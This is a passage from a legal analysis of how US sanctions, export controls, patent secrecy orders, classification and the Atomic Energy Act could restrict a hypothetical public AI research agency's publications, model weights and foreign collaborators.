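Neither ruling was final. President Biden revoked the TikTok orders in June 2021, before an appeals court had decided the question. Congress later passed a law requiring TikTok to be sold or banned, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. IEEPA's exceptions limit the president's powers under the act, but they don't prevent Congress from passing a new law.

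### Published research and open model weights

A finished scientific paper is a publication, so the president could not use IEEPA to stop the agency from sending it abroad. Unfinished work has less protection because Treasury rules don't exempt materials that are not yet "fully created" or services that help to create them. In 2003, the Treasury told the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which publishes journals, that it needed a license to edit papers by authors in Iran. The Treasury reversed itself in 2004. Under these rules, a sanctioned scientist might be free to send the agency a finished paper but not to help run the experiment behind it.

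The Washington judge thought the Treasury's rule went too far because the government can control information by restricting the services needed to produce it. That reasoning would help the agency if the government banned joint experiments to keep their results from spreading.

No court appears to have decided whether the exception covers model weights. A developer that published its weights publicly could argue that they are information and that the exception covers information in any format, not only the examples listed in the statute. The government could answer that weights are more like a machine than a paper or film, because people run them to do work. It could also cite the U.S. Code, which excludes some exports controlled under other laws from the exception. But that passage refers to sections of an older export law that Congress repealed in 2018, so it is unclear which exports it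 still excludes.

The developer's argument seems plausible for weights that anyone can download, but it is much weaker for weights that a laboratory gives to one foreign partner under contract, because that looks like an ordinary transfer of technology.

### Technology orders under IEEPA

Presidents have used IEEPA for several longer-lasting technology programs. The order that declared the May 2019 emergency lets the Commerce Department prohibit transactions in communications technology from suppliers tied to foreign adversaries. The department used this authority in 2024 to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky, and in January 2025 to restrict Chinese and Russian technology in internet-connected cars. President Trump renewed the emergency in May 2025. If the agency's cloud company relied on Chinese networking equipment, the department could use the order to make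 the company replace it.

In January 2021, another order directed Commerce to write rules requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. The department proposed them in January 2024, along with a duty to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could assist cyberattacks. It had not finalized the rules when President Biden left office a year later. Cloud companies have no duty to check anyone under the order without a final rule, but such a rule could force the agency's foreign scientists to prove their identity before using its compute.

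An August 2023 order restricted American investment in Chinese companies working on AI, advanced chips and quantum technology. The Treasury's rules implementing it took effect on January 2, 2025. In December 2025, Congress wrote a similar program into the annual defense law, so the restrictions no longer depend only on a declared emergency. The Treasury's existing rules remain in force until it replaces them. They would have little effect on the agency unless one of its partners wanted to invest in a Chinese company.

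### Export controls without an emergency

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is a permanent law that lets the Commerce Department require licenses for exports of goods, software and technology without a declared emergency. For most of the period from 2001 to 2018, the previous export law had lapsed, so presidents kept export controls in force under IEEPA, which requires a declared emergency.

Under the act, if the private laboratory shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign scientist in California, this counts as an export to the scientist's country, even though nothing was sent abroad. Lawyers call it a deemed export. The rule covers most scientists on work or student visas, but not permanent residents, refugees or people with asylum.

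On June 12, 2026, Commerce used a letter to impose a license requirement on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The department can send this kind of "is-informed" letter to a single company without first writing a general rule. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the step was unprecedented, and the requirement covered foreign persons anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reported that Anthropic had launched the models only days earlier and had trouble restricting access by nationality alone.

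Commerce withdrew the requirement 18 days later. Its June 30 letter, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), confirmed that Anthropic no longer needed a license, even for deemed exports. A letter imposing a similar requirement on the private laboratory could immediately remove foreign staff from the agency's project. If the laboratory couldn't separate users by nationality, it might have to shut out American researchers as well.

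Clause 2 of the example charter, which promises publication, gives the agency some protection. Commerce's rules generally exclude published information and fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily share and have accepted no restrictions on publishing. The 2018 act also incorporates IEEPA's exception for informational materials. But clause 3 reserves the agency's models for civilian users. If the agency keeps the weights private for that reason, it can't easily claim that they are published.

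A lawsuit would be harder to win under the 2018 export act than under IEEPA. In the TikTok case, the Washington judge also ruled against Commerce under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging agency decisions, because it had not considered the obvious alternative of letting TikTok's owner sell the company. Congress exempted most decisions under the export act from that kind of review, so the laboratory would have to argue that Commerce had exceeded its legal authority or violated the Constitution.

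### The present rules on chips and model weights

The Commerce Department changed its main AI export rules on November 19, 2026. Exporters already needed a license to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, or to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries wherever they operated, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended the license requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempted companies headquartered in the United States that meet reporting requirements.

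The new rule also covers companies that rent chips from a data center. Exporters now need a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides a large amount of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance," a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold. That is less than 1 percent of the cloud company's 100,000 chips in the DPA example.

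The rule applies to data centers abroad, so it would not affect the agency if the cloud company kept all its work in the United States. If the company also used an overseas data center, it would have to screen customers there. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters are expected to keep records of a data center's customer checks, including who owns each customer. Chips already installed can require a new authorization if the data center starts selling enough compute to restricted companies.

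Commerce's authority to regulate this kind of access is disputed. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the department had earlier told cloud companies that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the customer received no hardware, software or technology. The department had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought the 2018 act was not enough. A company challenging the rule could use both facts against the department. The June letter to Anthropic might have been open to the same objection where it restricted access to a model without a transfer of the weights.

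The November rule loosened the controls on model weights by removing a worldwide license requirement for the weights of the most advanced closed models (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule had created that requirement in January 2025, but Commerce never enforced it. No general rule now lists model weights as a controlled item, so the agency could usually share them with scientists in friendly countries. But Commerce could still send the laboratory a letter like the one it sent Anthropic.

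## Secrecy orders on patent applications

Export rules can stop the private laboratory from sharing its work with foreigners. If the laboratory applies for a patent, a secrecy order under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 can stop it from sharing the invention with Americans too. Congress first allowed secrecy orders in 1917, but only in wartime. The 1951 act permanently allowed them in peacetime as well.

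Suppose the laboratory funds its own research, invents a training method that halves the compute a model needs, and files a patent application. The US Patent and Trademark Office normally publishes an application after 18 months, but a secrecy order stops it from publishing the application or granting the patent.

### From the Patent Office to the Pentagon

Patent Office staff screen every application for national security risks. For a private invention, the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country* requires the office to show the application to the Pentagon, the Energy Department and any other agency the president has designated if the commissioner of patents thinks publication "might" harm national security. If the head of one of those agencies concludes that publication "would be detrimental to the national security," the commissioner must issue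 a secrecy order and cannot weigh the benefits of publication against the harm.

Few patent applications result in secrecy orders. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), still the fullest public account of the system, the Patent and Trademark Office received 107,409 applications in fiscal 1979, referred 4,829 to defense agencies and issued 243 secrecy orders. In 200 of those cases, the application already carried security markings when it arrived, but the other 43 applicants may have had no warning.

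The order could take one of three forms, according to USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). The mildest form controls disclosures that would break export law and permits patent filings in certain countries. The laboratory's American staff could keep using the method under this order, but the agency's foreign scientists might lose access. The second form requires the laboratory to handle the application as classified material. The third is a general order for cases that the other two don't fit.

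The laboratory can't avoid a secrecy order by filing abroad first. Under the provisions reproduced in WIPO's *Legislative Implementation of Flexibilities*, anyone who makes an invention in the United States needs a license to seek a foreign patent until six months after filing at home. An inventor who files abroad without one can lose the US patent. While a secrecy order is in force, the laboratory needs permission to file abroad even after the six months have passed. Willfully disclosing the invention or breaking the foreign filing rule carries a fine of up to $10,000, up to two years in prison, or both. The Patent Office can also treat a disclosed invention as abandoned, and the inventor then loses any claim for compensation.

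### Research that the government helped pay for

The standard is lower if the government has a "property interest" in the invention. The commissioner must then issue a secrecy order if the head of "the interested Government agency" believes that publication *might* harm national security.

This rule could protect the example agency. The House committee read the act as allowing only the agency holding the interest to ask for an order. On that reading, if the agency owned the method, its own director would decide whether to ask, and clause 2 would give the director a good reason to refuse. But the committee found that the Patent Office was showing such applications to defense agencies anyway, and called the practice contrary to the act.

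It is also unclear whether a license to use an invention counts as a property interest. A lawyer for the Atomic Energy Commission asked Congress about this in 1951, and the committee still had no answer in 1980. If the usual Bayh-Dole license counts, the Pentagon could argue that it is an interested agency too, because the license belongs to the whole government. If it doesn't count, a method the laboratory owns is a private invention, and the Pentagon can request an order under the stricter "would" standard.

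The agency's director might also invoke section 187 of the act, which exempts federal officers acting within the scope of their authority from the act's prohibitions and penalties, and argue that publishing falls within that scope because clause 2 requires it. The government could answer that Congress meant the exemption for officials who handle secret applications, and that a general duty to publish doesn't authorize anyone to ignore a specific order.

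### Renewal, and the effect of an emergency

An order lasts up to a year. The commissioner must renew it each year if the agency that requested it decides that the national interest still requires secrecy, and the act sets no limit on renewals. The laboratory can petition to have the order lifted or changed, but the Patent Office sends the petition to the defense agency to decide. If refused, the laboratory can appeal to the secretary of commerce. Only three appeals reached the secretary between 1958 and 1980, according to Patent Office records, and the government lifted each order before the secretary ruled.

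A secrecy order stays in force until one year after hostilities end in a war, or six months after the end of a national emergency declared by the president. The emergency President Truman declared in December 1950 kept orders in force without annual review until March 1979. When agencies then had to review the orders, they renewed about 3,300.

Read literally, the Invention Secrecy Act would keep every secrecy order in force today without yearly renewal, because dozens of declared national emergencies are in effect. Yet in April 2026 the Patent Office still described one-year terms and yearly renewals, probably because a declared emergency activates only the powers that the president names. A president could name this power, and agencies would then no longer have to justify each order every year.

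### How many orders, and on what

The Patent Office reports yearly totals, which Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* publishes:

| Fiscal year | New orders | Orders rescinded | In force at year's end | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 8 | 5,915 | 21 |
| 2021 | 61 | 0 | 5,976 | 29 |
| 2022 | 87 | 6 | 6,057 | 1 |
| 2023 | 125 | 27 | 6,155 | 25 |
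| 2024 | 356 | 40 | 6,471 | 0 |

The jump in 2024 came mainly from the Navy and the Air Force, which requested 281 of the 356 new orders. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) gives about 50 orders a year from some 600,000 applications, which fits 2020 and 2021 much better than 2024. A patent attorney in *Your patent sucks* said that 6,543 orders were in force in fiscal 2025 and that 18 of that year's new orders were on private inventors. Even in 2021, the worst year in the table for private inventors, only about one application in 20,000 received an order.

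The lists of technologies that guide the screening are mostly secret. The researcher Michael Ravnitzky obtained the 1971 list, which the Federation of American Scientists (2010) made available. It covers mostly military technology, but also solar cells and, as Nestor (2026) notes in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, inflatable boats. The government has released only the broad headings of the 2009 version, which match those of 1971. Nestor doubts that so much secrecy is necessary, because Britain published a similar list in 2008 with few redactions.

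Public records don't show whether AI methods are on the current list. No order on an AI invention appears to be public, but that is weak evidence that none exists, because the yearly figures don't break down orders by technology and an order still in force would normally keep the application hidden.

In 2012 the Patent Office asked for comments on withholding patents that might harm the country's economic security, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*. That broader standard could have covered much commercial AI research, but the Invention Secrecy Act's test is still national security.

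### The cryptography orders of 1978

The two best-known secrecy orders on academic and private work concern cryptography, which in the 1970s was moving from intelligence agencies into universities and companies. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, requested both orders.

George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, invented a cipher device to protect computers from intruders. The National Science Foundation helped fund his work, and the university's patent foundation filed the application in October 1977. On April 21, 1978, the patent foundation, Davida and one of his graduate students received a secrecy order. The order included no reason, end date or instructions for appealing, according to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982).

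Davida had no practical way to comply. His department had been sending a technical report on the device to anyone who asked, and he had included some of the material in a grant proposal. The order required him to report the names of people who had received the work, which would have drawn his colleagues into the case. He later told Congress that a university is not a place where people can keep secrets. The university's chancellor complained to the National Science Foundation, and newspapers reported the story. On June 15 the Patent Office lifted the order in a one-paragraph notice.

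Carl Nicolai and two other engineers received a secrecy order at about the same time, for an inexpensive voice scrambler they had planned to sell. It would let people talk by telephone or radio without eavesdroppers. The inventors took their story to *Science* magazine, which covered it in September, and the Associated Press followed. Reason's *Data Privacy* quotes a letter in which Senator Warren Magnuson asked the secretary of commerce to give them a hearing. They didn't get one, but the NSA decided that the danger was "less severe than originally perceived," and the Patent Office lifted the order on October 11. The inventors received their patent in February 1980.

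The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, told Congress that a mid-level employee had handled the Davida request and that the knowledge the agency was trying to protect had already spread. His staff had been divided over the scrambler. *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (Schneier, 2021) quotes an internal NSA history, according to which Inman chose to "err on the side of national security."

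Publicity came before the withdrawal in both cases and very likely hastened it, although the NSA also had a weak case against Davida because so many people had already seen his work. The act punishes disclosure of the invention, so the inventors could still complain publicly about the orders. A well-known AI laboratory could probably attract similar attention, but one that depended on Pentagon contracts might prefer to stay quiet.

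### Claiming compensation

An inventor can claim compensation for damage caused by the order and for any government use of the invention that results from the application. This right begins when the Patent Office says it would grant the patent if not for the order. The inventor applies first to the agency that requested the order. If they can't agree, the agency can pay up to 75 percent of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for more.

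This timing is a particular problem for AI because courts treat some software methods as unpatentable abstract ideas. An agency can request secrecy whether or not an invention is patentable, so if a patent examiner rejected the laboratory's training method, the order could stay in force and the right to compensation would never begin.

Even inventors who qualify for compensation have trouble collecting it. The House committee called the right to compensation "more illusory than real." It counted 29 claims filed with the Defense Department since 1945, about one for every thousand orders requested. The department had denied ten of them.

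Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, private inventors from Michigan, designed a way to protect aircraft from heat-seeking missiles. The Patent Office imposed secrecy orders at the Air Force's request in January 2009 and November 2013. In their *Complaint and Jury Demand* (2014), the Damnjanovics sought compensation and argued that the Invention Secrecy Act violated their freedom of speech. The case settled for $63,000, nearly seven years after the first order (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, *Order Entering Judgment*, 2015). Financial Advisor described the settlement as a rare payment to private inventors in *Congratulations, Your Genius Patent Is Now a Military Secret*.

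In *Linick v. USA* (U.S. Court of Federal Claims, 2012), an engineer received no compensation because he couldn't prove actual damage or show that the secrecy orders had caused it. An AI laboratory under a secrecy order would face the same difficulty, because it would have to prove what customers would have paid for a method it wasn't allowed to show them.

The Damnjanovics' free speech claim failed because the government had lifted the secrecy order before the court ruled in September 2015, and the judge held that they had no continuing injury that a declaration could remedy. Nestor points out that an inventor who sues while the order is in force may also lose, because the government can keep the evidence out of court as a state secret. As a result, no court has decided whether a secrecy order is an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before it occurs.

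Nestor thinks a private inventor could have a strong case against a secrecy order. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the government's own classified history of the Vietnam War, and a private inventor's idea never belonged to the government. She accepts that some inventions are dangerous enough to justify an order, so a court might uphold the act but strike down its use against a particular inventor.

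### Trade secrets and published research

The act applies only to inventions in patent applications, so it does not cover a training method that a laboratory keeps as a trade secret. Model weights are also largely outside the act, because a developer has no need to put them in a patent application. An order on a training method could affect weights only if releasing them would reveal the method. A laboratory could avoid these orders by keeping everything secret, but that would also break clause 2.

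The agency could instead publish first. Inman said that if Davida had published in academic journals, "there would have been no question of a secrecy order." US patent law gives inventors a year after their own publication to file, so the laboratory could release a paper and still apply for a US patent. It would probably lose patent rights in China and parts of Europe, where the rules are much stricter. The act contains no exception for published inventions, and the House committee found that the Patent Office could only try to persuade an agency not to request an order on one. Still, an order would achieve little once foreign researchers had read the paper.

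If the laboratory wants to publish, it has to do so before a secrecy order is issued. Under Patent Office rules, an order covers the subject matter of the application and stays in force even if the applicant abandons the application, so the laboratory couldn't withdraw its application and then publish.

An order would override clause 2 for the training method and for any paper that revealed it. The agency could still publish its other results. The other three clauses would remain in force, although defense officials would have read the application by then. If the Pentagon used the method in its own models, the laboratory could claim payment but could not make it stop.

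## Classification, and atomic information that is secret from its creation

The Invention Secrecy Act applies only when someone files a patent application, but classification can also stop the release of a research paper, a dataset or a set of model weights that nobody has tried to patent. The United States has two classification systems. Under the ordinary system, which presidents run by executive order, information remains unclassified until an official decides to classify it. Under the Atomic Energy Act, certain nuclear information is secret as soon as it exists, even if a student works it out at home.

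### What an official can classify

The ordinary rules come from Executive Order 13526, the White House's *Classified National Security Information*, which President Obama signed in December 2009. It was still in force on August 17, 2026, when ISOO (2026), the Information Security Oversight Office at the National Archives, issued a notice on appeals under it. An official may classify information only if:

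- the official holds classification authority from the president or from someone the president has authorized to grant it;
- the government owns or controls the information, or someone produced it by or for the government;
- the subject is on the order's list, which includes "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security"; and
- the official reasonably expects unauthorized disclosure to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

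The second condition makes a public program easier to classify than a private one. Suppose two teams independently discover how to make a model much better at finding software flaws, one at the private laboratory under its contract with the example agency and the other at a company that pays for its own research. The first team produced its method for the government, so an official could classify it, along with the weights of any model the laboratory trained for the agency. The order normally doesn't cover the company's method, so the government would need the company's cooperation or another law, such as export controls, to keep it secret.

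The nonprofit variant falls somewhere between the two. A grant usually supports the recipient's own work, so the nonprofit could argue that it did not produce its results "for" the government. But the order provides for classifying some grant-funded work. A grantee that believes its own results should be classified must protect them and send them to an agency with the relevant expertise, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify them. The grant agreement may also give the funding agency control over the nonprofit's records.

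The example agency's director could not classify anything without authority from the president. That limit gives the agency little protection, because the president could classify its results directly or give the director the authority. Between December 2001 and September 2002, President George W. Bush gave this authority to the heads of the health department, the Environmental Protection Agency and the agriculture department.

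An official who classifies a result must set a date or event for releasing it, normally within ten years and at most 25. Staff with access can challenge the decision inside the government, but the order gives no one a right to sue. A contractor or grantee who discloses the result can lose access to classified information, and the Espionage Act makes some disclosures a crime.

The order also allows an official to classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal something new and sensitive. If the agency assembled a training dataset from thousands of published papers, it might have to keep the dataset secret, even though the papers would stay public.

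Clause 2 of the example charter is part of a statute, so an executive order could not repeal it. But the government would probably argue that a general promise to publish leaves room for classification. It could also cite *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), in which the Supreme Court said that the president's control over national security information comes from the Constitution.

The government could classify tests of the agency's models without classifying the models themselves. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes an order of June 2, 2026 that called for a classified process to measure the cyber abilities of advanced AI models. The National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models." Developers take part voluntarily, but the example agency might be unable to publish what officials learned about its own model if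 it took part.

### Basic research and the 1985 directive

Executive Order 13526 bars officials from classifying "basic scientific research information not clearly related to the national security." This probably protects a paper on how neural networks learn, but probably not one on using them to break into computer systems, however basic the science. The official largely decides whether research is "clearly related" to national security.

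A second protection dates from September 21, 1985, when President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). The government feared that the Soviet Union was collecting American research for military use, but a National Academy of Sciences study had concluded in 1982 that open scientific communication contributed little to the loss of technology. The directive therefore left fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible." If national security required control over federally funded fundamental research, agencies had to classify it and could not impose vaguer restrictions on unclassified work.

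The directive defines fundamental research much as the export rules do, and excludes proprietary research and industrial development. Clause 2 would help the example agency show that its papers qualify. As under the export rules, the agency would have a weaker case for its model weights if it kept them private.

NSDD-189 also requires each agency to decide whether work needs classification before awarding a grant or contract for it, so a laboratory would know the terms before it hired anyone. But agencies must also review existing awards periodically, so a project can start open and become classified later. The directive makes an exception for restrictions in US statutes, including export-control law. The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic was a restriction of that kind.

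Both protections are presidential policy, and a president can change either without Congress. Executive Order 13526, which replaced a 1995 order, tells officials not to classify information if they have significant doubt about the need. President Clinton included that rule in the 1995 order, President George W. Bush removed it in 2003, and President Obama restored it in 2009. The limit on classifying basic research could disappear the same way. NSDD-189 has lasted longer. National Security Adviser Condoleezza Rice confirmed in November 2001, after the September 11 attacks, that it still applied, but that was also a policy decision and did not bind later presidents.

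As with secrecy orders, the agency's best protection may be to publish quickly. Once officials have declassified and released information, they can reclassify it only if they can reasonably recover it without drawing attention to it, which they could not do with a paper that thousands of people had downloaded.

### Information that no official has to classify

The Atomic Energy Act defines Restricted Data by subject. The definition, in 42 U.S.C. 2014(y), covers "all data" on three subjects: the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material, such as plutonium and enriched uranium; and the use of that material to produce energy. The only exception is data that the government has declassified or removed from the category. A new idea on one of these subjects fits the definition as soon as it exists, even if nobody has reviewed or stamped a document.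 Lawyers call such information "born secret" or "born classified," though neither phrase appears in the act.

The definition of Restricted Data does not mention who produced the data or who paid for it, so it covers private work. Silex Systems, an Australian company, developed a laser method for enriching uranium, and in June 2001 the Energy Department announced that some privately generated information about the method was Restricted Data. This is the only publicly known case in which the department has applied the category to private research in this way.

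Section 142 of the Atomic Energy Act sets out how information stops being Restricted Data. The Energy Department can declassify it after finding that publication would not create an "undue risk to the common defense and security." If the data mainly concern the military use of atomic weapons, the Energy Department and the Pentagon decide together, and the president settles disagreements. The two departments can also move such data into a category called Formerly Restricted Data, which remains classified despite its name. Restricted Data has no automatic release date. Executive Order 13526 leaves Restricted Data to the act, so a president could not change what the act makes secret by rewriting the order.

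Creating Restricted Data is not a crime in itself. Under section 224, a person who communicates it intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can go to prison for life. The maximum is ten years if the person only had "reason to believe" it would have that effect. Under section 227, a federal employee or contractor who knowingly gives Restricted Data to an unauthorized person faces a fine of up to $12,500, and prosecutors do not have to prove any expected harm. The laboratory in the example charter is a federal contractor, so section 227 would apply to it. A company with no government work would face only the broader offenses.

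The attorney general can also ask a court for an injunction against anyone who is "about to" violate the act. For publication, this power matters more than prosecution, because a prosecution comes after the secret is out.

### From the 1946 act to civilian nuclear power

Physicists began withholding nuclear research before any law required it. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, recount that Leo Szilard and others kept papers unpublished in 1940 for fear of helping Nazi Germany. One unpublished result showed that graphite worked well in a reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong, turned to heavy water instead, and never obtained enough of it.

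Congress made secrecy a legal duty in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It defined Restricted Data broadly because the government then controlled almost all nuclear work. The Atomic Energy Commission could release this data only if publication would not harm the common defense and security.

By 1954 Congress wanted private companies to build nuclear power plants, which required access to secret research. The new act kept the born-secret rule and added weapon "design" to the definition, but it eased the test for release to "undue risk" and let companies apply for access. Under current rules in the eCFR, a person who needs Restricted Data on civil uses of atomic energy for a business, profession or trade can apply to the Energy Department for a permit.

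The 1954 changes allowed a civilian industry without making its information public. A company with a permit can use the data but cannot publish it. An AI program under a similar law could keep its civilian purpose and still lose clause 2.

### *United States v. Progressive*

Only one court has ruled directly on the born-secret rule, in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer with no security clearance, wanted to show that secrecy about nuclear weapons was hindering public debate. He read published material, interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees, and worked out an account of how a hydrogen bomb operates. *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print it as "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It."

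The Energy Department received a copy of the article before publication. It told the magazine that the article contained Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. When the magazine refused, the government sued. Judge Robert Warren heard from both sides and issued a temporary order against publication on March 9. Later that month, he replaced the order with a preliminary injunction in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979).

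The experts agreed that the article was accurate but disagreed about whether it was dangerous, according to EBSCO. Government witnesses said it could help others build a fusion bomb. Defense witnesses said that scientists already knew the information and that anyone could find it in public sources. One expert statement, reproduced in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, located the basic concept in 11 lines of the manuscript. The government replied that the danger came from combining ideas that no one had published together before.

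Warren accepted that the article was not a manual for building a bomb at home, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country develop one faster. He saw no reason the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy. He distinguished the article from the Pentagon Papers, which were a history of past decisions, and noted that the government now relied on a specific statute. In his view, the article met the test two justices had set in the Pentagon Papers case, which requires direct, immediate and irreparable harm.

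Warren also considered that wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe First Amendment rights, in what he believed was the first injunction of its kind in American history (*U.S. v. The Progressive*). Time's *A judge uses "prior restraint"* quotes him as saying that wrongly allowing publication "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all." He had suggested mediation over the disputed passages, but the magazine had declined.

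The injunction lasted about six months. In May, a researcher working for the defense found government reports with similar information on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, where officials had put them after declassifying them by mistake. Warren still refused to lift the injunction. The magazine appealed, and a federal appeals court heard the case on September 13. Three days later the *Press Connection*, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a long letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that described much of what the government was trying to suppress. The government dropped the case the next day because the injunction could no longer keep the information secret. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue.

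Dropping the case also let the government avoid an appeals court ruling on the born-secret rule. Warren's decision does not bind other courts, and no later case has tested the rule against the First Amendment.

### Would the rule survive First Amendment review?

Defenders of the rule can point out that the Supreme Court has never treated the ban on prior restraints as absolute. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Court accepted that the government could stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. A working weapon design could cause far more deaths, and nobody can take it back after publication. Congress has also named the subjects it considers dangerous, which gives a judge more to base a ruling on than an official's claim that a document is sensitive.

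Critics answer that the definition covers far more than weapon designs. It includes decades-old data, harmless data and ideas that private citizens developed without seeing a government secret. Morland argued in 2005 that because it also includes the *use* of atomic weapons, it denies free-speech protection to discussion of the one public policy that has ever put the nation's survival at risk. Warren also relied on what the article *could* do, although the test he applied, from Justice Potter Stewart's opinion in the Pentagon Papers case, was whether disclosure would "surely" cause irreparable damage.

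Both sides may be right about different cases. Warren also found a grave danger, so he did not hold that a subject's being on the list was enough for an injunction. A court could follow him and stop publication of a new, detailed weapon design, but refuse to suppress an old measurement that happens to fit the definition. The born-secret rule would then survive, but the government would have to prove harm each time it wanted to stop a publication.

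### When a model's output or weights could contain Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act makes no exception for text that a machine writes. Suppose a user asks the example agency's model about nuclear physics and gets an accurate description of a weapon component that remains classified. As the definition is worded, that answer is Restricted Data, even if the model trained only on public papers. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI "Born Secret"?*, compare this with Morland's article, since a model can also combine scattered public facts into something no one has published. An answer that contains only information the Energy Department has declassified is not Restricted Data.

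The laboratory would have trouble telling the two apart. Someone with the right clearance would have to check the answer, and might be unable to tell the laboratory what was wrong with it.

Zhang and Henderson think a developer is very likely to be liable if its model produces such an answer. That seems too strong for criminal liability. If the company does no government work, prosecutors would have to show that it intended harm or had reason to believe the data would injure the United States or help a foreign nation. But Zhang and Henderson point out that once Warren had found the article dangerous, he more or less assumed the magazine had reason to believe this. Several AI developers have publicly warned that their models might assist nuclear weapons work, and the government could quote those warnings against them. An injunction or a subpoena for the model's outputs is a more realistic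 threat than prison.

Weights are harder to fit into the act. Zhang and Henderson suggest that openly released weights might be born secret if users can extract nuclear secrets from them. If the model instead stays on the developer's own servers and the developer can block the dangerous answers, they argue, perhaps only the outputs would be Restricted Data. This distinction makes practical sense, but it is hard to find in the definition, which doesn't depend on whether anyone can reach the data. A secret in a locked cabinet is still Restricted Data. Blocking the answers does help the developer show that it hasn't communicated the secret.

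On either view, the laboratory would be safer keeping the weights private and filtering the model's answers than publishing the weights. Clause 3 already encourages this. If the Energy Department decided that the weights contained Restricted Data, the agency could no longer share them with its foreign scientists or with ordinary civilian users, and it would probably have to move them to a secure site or retrain the model without the dangerous knowledge.

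The government has started testing models for this risk. In October 2024, President Biden told the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration to develop such tests, including some that use Restricted Data. In August 2025, Anthropic announced that it and the nuclear agency had built a filter that distinguished worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones with 96 percent accuracy in early trials. Filters and tests can reduce dangerous answers, but they don't determine whether a model's weights are legally secret. Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish clear thresholds, because smaller developers can't rely on the private contacts that large laboratories have with officials.

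The problem is unlikely to arise with a model for medicine. It is more likely in a program that works on nuclear fuel or fusion, as the Genesis Mission does, because some fusion research overlaps with the physics of hydrogen bombs.

### Proposals to make AI research secret from its creation

The Atomic Energy Act covers only nuclear subjects, so it applies to almost no AI research. Mark and Scher examine whether Congress could write a similar law for AI. They consider research classification a sound way to keep dangerous methods from malicious actors, though they don't say it should take priority over other policies. Under their proposal, Congress would authorize certain agencies to classify kinds of AI research, including work done outside the government. Anyone who published that research would face penalties like those for disclosing other classified information.

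They think Congress would have to pass a new statute. No agency now has the power to classify private AI research, and the major questions doctrine would make it hard to find that power in an older law. They reject the Defense Production Act as a substitute because Congress wrote it to secure supplies for national defense, not to stop people from releasing information.

An agency would also need rules defining which research was secret, and rulemaking is slow compared with how quickly AI methods change. White House review of a proposed rule can take 90 days, public comment another 30 to 60 or more, and review of the final rule another 90. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt the agency from much of this procedure. An exemption would let the agency keep up with the research, but outside scientists would lose their chance to object before a rule made their work secret.

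The First Amendment would be a bigger obstacle. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat an order against publishing AI research as a prior restraint, so the government would have to prove direct, immediate and irreparable harm. In 1979 the government could point to the known effects of hydrogen bombs. Mark and Scher acknowledge that it had no comparable evidence for AI as of September 2025, and that a judge might find predictions of harm too speculative.

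The Constitution probably protects AI research papers and training code more than it protects model weights. In *Bernstein v. Department of State*, a case about encryption software, courts treated source code as speech because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other, although the appeals court later withdrew its opinion. But no one reads weights for their ideas, and Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues on similar grounds that developers have no general right to publish them. It would therefore be easier for Congress to restrict the release of dangerous models than to make research secret from its creation.

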